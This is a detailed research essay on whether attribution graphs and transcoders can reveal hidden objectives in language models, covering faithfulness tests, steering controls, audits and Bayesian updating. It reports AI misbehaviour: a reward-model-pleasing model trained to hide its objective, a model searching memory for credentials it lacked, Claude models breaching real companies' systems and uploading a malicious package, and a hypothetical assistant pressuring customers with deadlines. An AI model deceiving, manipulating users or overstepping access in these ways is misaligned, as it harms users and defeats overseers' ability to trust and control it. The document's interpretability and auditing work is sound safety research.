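Nobody knows the true steps a language model takes, so the evidence that a graph can show false ones is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contribution to the most likely token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the direct contribution built up steadily over the whole model.

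The two tools also produced different graphs of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". In the CLT graph, features for individual tokens led almost directly to "sell", as if the model had memorised the text. The graph made with per-layer transcoders also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and the researchers found no counterpart to these in the CLT graph. When they suppressed the verb features in the original model, it wrote "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, which the model can't have memorised.

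This is decent evidence that the CLT graph left something out, but Lange and colleagues admit they can't be certain. The per-layer transcoders could instead have added structure that the model doesn't use.

CLTs don't always push most of their features into the first layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger CLT for Qwen3-8B with a fixed budget of 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely over the model's 36 layers. An equal split would have given each layer 10. The third layer received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But the peak was 14.4 features in layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest,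 so this CLT could still have represented many intermediate steps.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for a more direct sign of faithfulness by comparing the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so two components with the same mechanism should have similar Jacobians. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely resembled one of the MLP's own neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

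The features that did not resemble neurons were also less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. At most of the sizes they tried, most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron-like. Even when each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, it is risky to treat it as a step in the model.

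These results come from per-layer transcoders, so per-layer graphs are not automatically faithful either. In a preliminary study of two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They read this as a sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful. However, the Jacobian only describes small changes, and a feature that matched an interpretable combination of several neurons would not count as neuron-like.

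### Shorter paths and missing motives

Ameisen and colleagues give the clearest example of a step that a CLT may hide, and it comes from their own CLT. In the graph made with per-layer transcoders, the chain of Copenhagen features that their CLT collapsed into layer 1 also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does the same, their CLT is unfaithful here.

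Some of the difference in average path length between the two tools (2.3 steps against 3.7) is harmless, because the CLT merges features that repeat each other. Some of it may be lost computation, but we can't tell how much from the averages. Lange and colleagues suggest testing this by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if both layers are only amplifying the same feature, but break if the later layer needs the earlier one's result to compute something new.

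The missing steps could be the ones that matter most for claims about goals. Reasoning is instrumental when a system chooses an action because it will lead to something else. For example, the shopping assistant might see a customer hesitate, work out that a deadline would hurry them into buying, and therefore mention that an offer ends tonight. A cross-layer transcoder could replace these steps with features for hesitation that directly promote "ends tonight", and the graph would show a harmless sales habit. One way to tell the two apart is to have the customer say that deadlines always put them off. An assistant that reasons instrumentally should then stop mentioning the deadline, while one with a habit would probably go on.

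The sparsity penalty favors CLT graphs that leave out intermediate steps, so a missing step is only weak evidence that the model doesn't plan or reason instrumentally. An intermediate step that appears despite the penalty is more credible. The "rabbit" features in the carrot couplet are an example, although researchers could still have misread what they do.

Direct edges deserve some suspicion for the same reason. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" and the support for "chocolate" that bypassed the bias features may both be real, but a CLT that skipped steps could also have produced these edges.

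### How well do graphs predict interventions?

Steering the original model is the main way to check whether it takes the steps shown in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered all the effects correctly and 0 that its ordering was unrelated to theirs. A feature's influence through the whole graph also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its direct edge or its activation did.

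*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives some independent support for choosing features by attribution. In every combination of model and task, removing features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than removing features chosen by correlation.

A correlation of 0.72 makes a graph a good guide to which features are worth testing. But influence scores have no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared them with only the size of each change. A graph could do well on this measure and still be wrong about whether one feature promotes or suppresses another.

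They also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model, keeping attention fixed in both, and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer on, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got considerably worse with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Larger cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones, so simply adding features is unlikely to solve the problem. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer them.

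The graphs are therefore most reliable over short distances. A claim that an objective acts through a long chain of features depends on the predictions that were least accurate in this test.

### What a successful steering experiment proves

Steering with attention frozen confirms direct edges almost automatically. In the Dallas example, if the patched range of layers ends where the later feature takes its input, removing the Dallas feature must lower that input by 0.8, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge.

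If a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will reduce B more or less by construction. The real test is whether C and the word then change, because that depends on the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues typically reported only the range of layers with the largest effect, which can also make the result look stronger than it is. One reason to choose the range this way is that one ending too late overwrites the effects they want to see. But the best of many attempts will look better than a typical one even if the graph is wrong, so control features need the same number of attempts.

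Most experiments also steer whole groups of features, and a group can have the expected effect even if some of its members do something else. In the acronym example, the group for words starting with D had six features, while the group for "A" as the next letter had one. Reversing that single feature's activation hardly affected the answer, and the researchers had to set it to −5 times its normal value to see an effect. Features are normally either inactive or positive, so a negative activation puts the model in an artificial state. The feature's effect in that state may differ from its effect in an ordinary conversation.

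Changes in the model's output are the best evidence, because the original model's later layers produce them and researchers can read them without relying on the CLT's features. They are especially convincing when the graph predicts a specific new answer. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Researchers would have missed this partial failure if they had predicted only that the answer would change.

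A correct prediction about the output doesn't prove that the graph has the right steps. In the XOR network, when e, h and i are all 1, one of the CLT's lookup features writes e and h to the first layer's output and i, the answer, directly to the second's. If researchers remove only the feature's contribution to the first layer, i should stay at 1 according to the CLT. In fact, e and h fall to 0, the real second layer has nothing to add up, and i falls to 0 as well. Someone who checks only that suppressing the feature removes the answer would miss this mismatch and call the test a success.

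### Useful controls

A steering result is more convincing if researchers do most of the following:

- Run the same procedure without changing any feature. Encoding and decoding activations can alter a model's behaviour on its own, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this as its baseline.
- Steer randomly chosen features that are equally active, as in the Qwen-3 study of articles and nouns, with the same strength and the same choice of layers.
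- Measure side effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect on the intended target by the average effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 suggests general damage.
- Check the sign. The first version of the steering code in that study always pushed in the positive direction. For a feature that pointed the other way, it measured an effect of exactly zero, which was an error in the code.
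- Keep activations within the range that occurs in normal use, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires for a valid edit.
- Choose the labels, groups, layers and strengths on some prompts and test them on others.
- Repeat the experiment with attention free to change.
- Block the intermediate step on its own, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

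The last control is the most relevant to instrumental reasoning. To claim that the shopping assistant mentions a deadline because it expects this to hurry the customer, researchers would need to suppress that expectation while leaving the features for hesitation unchanged. If the assistant still mentions the deadline, the expectation was probably not the reason.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

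Another approach is to trace the original MLP neurons, so that there is no trained imitation to diverge from them. Arora and colleagues, whose circuits for verbs and state capitals came up earlier, select neurons with a linear approximation but evaluate the resulting circuit in the original model. They let the circuit's neurons keep their real activations and set all the others to their averages over a dataset. Then they calculate

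faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every unit under study set to its average. If m is 4.0, 3.8 and 0 for these three, the faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also do the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and keeping everything else intact. This should bring m close to 0, and if it does not, the circuit is incomplete.

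For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state". On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These results support the two-step account of the Dallas prompt in a different model and without a CLT.

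The method still treats attention patterns as fixed when it calculates edges, so, like the original graphs, it misses any influence that works by changing those patterns. The researchers also had to exclude 12 neurons by hand, and they say a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Neurons may also be too coarse for some concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that recognised particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. However, with a small trained correction, the most active neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed its activations less accurately. Transcoders may therefore use some of their features to represent details that hardly affect what the model does. An auditor might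 need a transcoder to find a concept as specific as the Oxford study of reward models, and could then check in the model's own neurons whether the concept has the effects shown in the graph.

A more radical option is to train a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their summary, they say that such models are extremely expensive to train and deploy, and that the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on small tasks, but gives four lines of evidence that the procedure for cutting a model down to a circuit can misrepresent how the model works.

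## Can graphs of single prompts show a lasting objective?

Even a graph with no error nodes, fully explained attention and only steps the model really takes would explain just one token on one prompt. A lasting objective would have to affect what the model does in many contexts. If a graph shows that brand features influenced the shopping assistant's choice of kettle, it is evidence about one word in one answer. Before calling this an objective, researchers would have to find the same internal state steering its repair advice and review summaries towards the same end.

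An edge in one graph can change strength or disappear on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that circuit research should ultimately produce units and connections that are valid everywhere, and that their own graphs fall short of this because they are valid only locally.

Researchers can sometimes see the model reuse a single feature across contexts. The graph for 36 + 59 contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Addition isn't an objective, because the model uses it for whatever task the text requires, but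 similar evidence for the brand features would be a good start.

### Why the graphs don't add up

The obvious approach is to make graphs for many prompts and look for shared features. One obstacle is feature splitting, as happened with the narrow "say during" features described earlier. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover. For example, a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles. A general feature for favouring the brand could have similar gaps in the most common contexts.

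Lindsey and colleagues measured the overlap on simple prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, because the other 10 fell below the pruning threshold at least once. An auditor who compared only the pruned graphs would have missed half of these shared features.

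The sharing that researchers find this way is therefore only a lower bound, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. Merging features into supernodes recovers some of the sharing they miss, but researchers group the features by hand and could overstate it. Someone who expects to find an objective could take features for "reliable appliances" in one graph and "genuine spare parts" in another, and label both groups "favours the brand". The two graphs would then appear to share a state only because of the labels.

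Even a feature that two graphs really share may have different effects in each. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for 4 + 5 push the model to write "9" by default. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, they also activate features for which 9 is an intermediate result on the way to 27.

### Weights that hold on every prompt

Another route is to ignore prompts and read the connections from the CLT itself. Along the residual stream, an edge is the source's activation times a fixed weight, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight:

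Vₛₜ = (Σⱼ dₛⱼ) · eₜ

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for edges.

Interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

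Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with statistics on which features are active together:

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is on each token. If two features have a virtual weight of 0.5 but are never active together, their corrected weight is 0. If two others have a virtual weight of only 0.02 but the source's weighted average activation is 10, their corrected weight is 0.2. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

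The second pair also shows the drawback, since its high score comes almost entirely from the statistics. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections like this, where the virtual weight is tiny but the corrected weight is large. The correction also handles suppression badly, and the formula leaves out all effects that pass through attention.

Hidden objectives pose a further problem because they may affect behavior only rarely. Suppose the assistant's "urge the customer to buy" feature is active in thousands of ordinary sales conversations, and a feature for the brand's bankruptcy activates it in one. The bankruptcy feature's average activation over all those conversations is close to zero, so its corrected weight will be too, even if it completely determines what the assistant does in that conversation.

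The method has worked best in narrow domains. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues followed corrected weights backwards from a general feature for harmful requests to features for particular kinds of harm. An auditor could follow weights forwards from a suspected objective. In the model trained to please reward models, for example, the main bias feature's outgoing weights might suggest which of the 52 behaviours depend on it, including those nobody has yet prompted.

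### Averaging many graphs

Lindsey and colleagues also made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to each other in the corrected weights. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning, so refusal seems to involve more than a single yes-or-no switch.

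For the shopping assistant, an average over 200 recommendations of the brand would include any objective behind all of them, but also features for being an assistant, answering politely and discussing products. The auditor would need a second average, over similar conversations in which the assistant recommended something else, and would look for features that matter only in the first.

Averages can also make separate mechanisms look like one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for the same grammatical task depending on the sentence template. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants that differed in features such as sentence structure. A circuit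 found on one variant also accounted for the other in fewer than half of the pairs. When the researchers mixed two different tasks, existing methods returned a single circuit that combined both mechanisms.

These studies used other kinds of circuit, but averaging attribution graphs carries the same risk. If the assistant has separate habits for kettles, repairs and reviews, the average could look like a single mechanism for favouring the brand. Researchers therefore have to check each context separately to see whether the same features matter.

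The size of the units also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares how much accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is removed and when other tasks' circuits are removed. For circuits made of features, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy more, by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy, but for circuits made of larger components there was no difference. If removing a large component changes the assistant's behaviour in many contexts, the model may simply use that component for everything.

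### Testing groups of features on new prompts

Reading a graph takes a trained person one to two hours, so drawing supernodes by hand for hundreds of prompts is impractical. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features automatically by how they respond to new prompts:

1. Make a graph for a prompt, such as the Dallas one in Gemma-2 2B.
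2. Have a language model write four or five similar prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Record where each feature is most active in each of these prompts.
4. Use fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name, and merge features that share both.

One feature was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a feature for that verb. In the new prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labeled it "say capital".

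The researchers tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and activating those for Texas, while letting attention change. The model switched to Austin for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when the Texas features came from a diagram made by a person. Random features never caused the switch, and features chosen only for their high influence caused it for at most 6 states.

They then applied the same rules to three other kinds of question:

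| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labeled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures come from a lenient test, in which a swap counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of several strengths. With the single best combination at a fixed strength, the success rate for state capitals was 43.6%, still far above the rate for random features.

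A failed swap also revealed a wrong label. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, activating the features labeled "company" made the model write "Rift", the name of the Oculus headset, instead of the founder's name, because the features represented the product.

For three of the four kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. This adds to the doubts about the experiments on the model trained to please reward models, because those experiments only suppressed features.

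Birardi and Paulo tested only two-step factual questions in one small model, and they did not check how much their results depend on the thresholds in their rules. It is also less clear what to substitute for an objective than for a state capital, although a rival brand would be a reasonable choice for the shopping assistant.

### Where to start tracing

Every graph so far started from a token, which works when a single token reveals the behaviour. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues could trace them from "I". The reminder about 9-1-1 was harder to trace this way because it could begin with "Remember" or "By the way". If the assistant favours its brand by choosing which facts to mention, there may be no single word for an auditor to trace from.

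Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from an action, such as making a suggestion or refusing, when a hidden goal produces no "smoking gun" token. The researcher first finds a direction in the model's activations that stands for the action. One way is to subtract the average activations when the model isn't making a suggestion from the average when it is. Call the result v. It takes the place of the target's encoder vector in the edge formula:

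Aₛᵥ = aₛ Σⱼ dₛⱼᵀ Jⱼᵥ v

Each edge then measures how much a feature pushes the model towards making a suggestion, whatever the wording. The direction v could accompany suggestions without causing them, so researchers should first check that adding v to the activations makes the model suggest something.

An auditor could also search thousands of conversations for places where the activations point strongly along v. This would find attempts in many wordings, and perhaps some that never appeared in the text. Graphs from a sample of these places would show whether the same features repeatedly contribute to the attempts. But the search can only find actions that the auditor thought to define.

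### Long agent transcripts

An agent that works on a task for hours may write tens of thousands of tokens, any of which could have its own graph. The computation needed for one graph grows with the number of active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest CLT has 235 active features per token, so a 10,000-token transcript would have about 2.35 million. Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to 7,500 features, which would cover 0.3% of them. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can explore the most influential features first and count the rest as errors, but this is likely to leave out a weak and persistent influence.

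Agents also read their own earlier text. Suppose a purchasing agent writes "prefer supplier A" in its notes and orders from supplier A 40 steps later. A graph of the order will lead back to the note, but this would be true of any agent that follows its notes. To find out whether an objective was involved, researchers would need to look at a graph of the agent writing the note.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes the same problem in tools that trace answers back to the input. These tools become extremely slow on long reasoning and tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate text. The paper's method, FlashTrace, analyses a whole span of words at once, traces influence back through the reasoning, and is over 130 times faster than earlier methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also traces influence through earlier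 outputs, but its "attribution graph" links pieces of text and contains no features. Neither tool would reveal an objective, but they could help an auditor find the note.

### What a test over many prompts would need

A convincing test for a lasting objective in the shopping assistant would need the controls described earlier, such as testing on new prompts and steering other features that are always active when the model plays the assistant. It would also have to include:

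- A specific claim, such as "these features steer the assistant towards selling the brand".
- Contexts that share no topic, wording or format, with results for each one as well as the average.
- Cases in which the objective and a habit predict different behaviour.
- Experiments that activate the features where the assistant was behaving normally.
- A comparison with a version of the model that should not have the objective, such as a copy from before the relevant training.
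- A count of the prompts on which the graphs explained nothing. At the success rate of about a quarter that Lindsey and colleagues report, 20 contexts would yield about five useful graphs.

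## How much should a graph change our belief in a hidden objective?

The tests so far for the shopping assistant begin with a suspicion that it favours a brand. An auditor who receives a new model usually has no such lead. The assistant might favour a brand, flatter its developer, collect customers' addresses or do nothing wrong. How much a graph should change our belief therefore depends partly on whether the method can find an objective that the auditor has not been told about.

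### Searching without knowing the answer

The closest thing to a test of this is the blind audit in which Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate the model trained to please reward models. The audit did not test attribution graphs. Its interpretability work used a sparse autoencoder, trained partly on the fictional documents about reward models, which could find features but did not trace how one feature affects another. Lindsey already knew the objective when he and his colleagues made their graphs of the model, so we can't estimate from those graphs how often the method would uncover an unknown one.

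Auditors can also use methods that take less effort and need only the model's text. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. In third-person sampling, the model completes an unfinished passage explaining why an assistant behaves strangely. The model's training against confession had covered neither situation. Sheshadri and colleagues, who built the public replication, report that Marks and colleagues got information about reward-model biases from 1.2% of samples with user persona sampling and 11.4% with third-person sampling. At the higher rate, an auditor who drew 20 independent samples would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one such answer, so it was possible to get a strong clue about that model without looking inside it.

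The replication, based on Llama 3.3 70B, is harder to audit from its text. After the model was trained not to confess, both sampling methods revealed almost nothing. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues then ranked sparse autoencoder features by their total activation on the token that marks the assistant's turn, and examined the top 20. One feature was active where the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on mentions of the Oxford study in the fictional documents.

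The researchers did not run an audit, so they are unsure whether this feature would have helped an auditing team. Knowing that the feature usually represents technical text would not have helped. An auditor who checked where it was active in conversations would have found a list of odd habits that seemed to share a source. That is a useful lead, but the list contains no reference to reward models, and the researchers recognised the habits because they already had the list of biases.

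An auditor with access to the training data could search it for passages that activate the feature and would soon find the Oxford study. Without that access, the same feature might suggest only that the model tends to add unnecessary details.

### What Anthropic has used the graphs for

Anthropic also used attribution graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The model's *System Card* (February 2026), a report on its abilities and safety, describes two cases. The team made these graphs with weakly causal crosscoders, a different kind of learned dictionary from the CLT.

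In the first case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features for bugs and deception, so the researchers asked whether the model intended to deceive.

The graph contained two competing mechanisms. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output promoted the wrong answer. An "ends in 91" feature on the user's question promoted the right one, because the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The second mechanism outweighed the first, and Anthropic concluded that the number came from the model's earlier calculation "rather than any intentional deception".

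This is good evidence of where 491 came from, but weaker evidence of intent. A model that wanted to hide the tool's mistake would also have needed a source for the correct number, and its earlier calculation was the obvious one. To settle the question of intent, researchers would need to know why the model used that calculation and why it credited the number to the tool. The published diagram contains no features that explain either choice.

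Features for deception did become active after the model had written "491". The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and it described the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response. Activity after a token can't have caused that token, so Anthropic reasonably takes this activity as a sign that the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it. But the same activity could affect whether the model later corrects itself, which a graph of "491" can't show.

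The second case came from training. The model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48, with growing signs of distress in its written reasoning. The graph traced "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. Training records independently support this explanation, since they show that the answer 48 was mistakenly rewarded. This graph therefore deserves more confidence than the one for the tool result.

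In both cases, the researchers started from one strange output and had specific explanations to compare. They were not searching for an unknown objective, and each time the graph supported a fairly innocent explanation.

In the same system card, the researchers also reason from a missing signal. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying this would undermine them. That reason made little sense, so the researchers worried that it was a cover story. Without making a graph, they checked which features were active on that part of the reply. The only ones they found for concealment or false excuses were already active on the user's request. They took this as evidence that the model genuinely saw the request as harmful. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a real cover story would activate such features, which nobody knows.

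### Other internal methods since then

Attribution graphs are not among the recurring methods in Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. That card relies on sparse autoencoder features, steering, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and activation verbalizers, a new name for Anthropic's activation oracles. The team sometimes used gradients to estimate which features affected an output, but did not trace the steps between features. The internal analysis in Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise uses features, vectors and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences.

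Neither card explains the change, but scale is a likely reason. For Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers ran natural language autoencoders on tens of thousands of training episodes. People have to read graphs one by one, so covering that many episodes with graphs would be impossible.

One experiment on Claude Mythos Preview bears directly on how to read a graph. The model lacked the credentials it needed for a coding task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing this feature made the model search less and try ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

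Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. Strengthening the feature slightly can make the action more likely by making it more salient, while strengthening it a lot can trigger a refusal. An edge from a "deception" feature to a false statement is therefore poor evidence that the model has a goal of deceiving. The feature may be part of how the model detects that something is wrong, and its effect may reverse at a different strength.

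In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and one question was whether it believed this. Anthropic examined the model's internals mainly with natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

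For 234 of its actions, the model explicitly said that its environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. The company puts the most trust in written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

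Some of the most informative experiments in that assessment changed what the model knew. The researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model said the internet might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it uploaded the package about as often as before. When the researchers stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. This is close to the test proposed earlier for telling an objective from a habit, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

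### Scoring features over many completions

OpenAI researchers have used attribution differently, to find the features behind a known kind of misbehaviour without tracing a graph. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad completions of the same prompts. For each completion, they estimated how much a feature at one middle layer had contributed:

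δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the completion, where a lower loss means the completion is more probable. The first factor measures how much increasing the feature would help produce the completion, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level.

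Suppose that for a bad completion, g · d is −0.5 and the feature is 2.0 above its average. Then δ is 1.0, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 1.0. If δ for a good completion of the same prompt is 0.2, the difference of 0.8 measures how much more the feature lowers the loss on the bad completion. Averaging this difference over tokens and prompts removes much of what the two completions have in common.

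The researchers used this method to score features by their estimated effect on behaviour in two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information (35 pairs of completions), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). They then steered with the 100 highest-scoring features in each case. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

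The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable".

Finding one internal state behind two quite different kinds of bad behaviour doesn't show that a model has a lasting objective. The state can drive both without representing a goal that either serves. For example, a provocative tone could explain both.

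### A worked example

How much a finding should change our belief depends on three numbers. The prior is the probability we gave to a hidden objective before the audit. The detection rate is the chance that the audit reports a hidden objective if one exists, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it reports one if none exists.

Suppose an auditor gives a 10% probability to a hidden objective in the shopping assistant. An audit with attribution graphs has a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If the audit reports an objective, Bayes' rule gives

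P(objective | finding) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

If it reports nothing,

P(objective | no finding) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.076

Among 1,000 such assistants, 100 would have a hidden objective, and the audit would find 30 of them. It would also wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. So 30 of the 75 flagged assistants (40%) would have a hidden objective, as would 70 of the 925 that passed (about 7.6%).

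So a finding makes a hidden objective four times as likely as before, while finding nothing hardly changes our belief. Lindsey and colleagues also think that finding nothing warrants only a very modest update. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a detection rate of 30% would be optimistic for a single graph. It makes more sense for an audit that uses many graphs.

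A researcher can understand how a model answered a question and still miss a motive, so the quarter is not a detection rate. In the other three quarters, an unreadable graph should not change our belief at all if it was just as likely to be unreadable whether or not the model has a hidden objective. An auditor who counts it as evidence that the model has no hidden objective will become too confident.

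All three numbers in the example are made up. Nobody has measured the detection and false alarm rates of attribution graphs on a varied set of models, some with hidden objectives and some without.

### How the weaknesses of graphs change the result

The known weaknesses of the graphs affect the two rates differently. The table keeps the prior at 10% and changes the rates, again with invented numbers:

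| Situation | Detection | False alarm | Belief after a finding | Belief after no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| The objective is mostly in error nodes | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| The objective mostly directs attention | 15% | 5% | 25% | 9.0% |
| The graph skips or invents steps | 20% | 8% | 22% | 8.8% |
| The labels reflect what the auditor expected | 30% | 20% | 14% | 8.9% |
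| Strong controls on every finding | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |

If the dictionary has no feature for the objective, the auditor is unlikely to detect it, so a clean result is less reassuring. A positive finding is also weaker evidence, because when an audit rarely detects real objectives, a larger share of its findings are false alarms.

Fixed attention patterns also lower the detection rate, and they can cause false alarms when researchers steer the model without letting attention change. A replacement model that takes different steps from the original can hide a real motive or suggest a false one.

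An analyst's expectations mostly raise the false alarm rate, because every assistant has features for persuasion, rules and wrongdoing that could be arranged into a diagram suggesting a hidden objective. These features are often active for ordinary reasons. When Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it.

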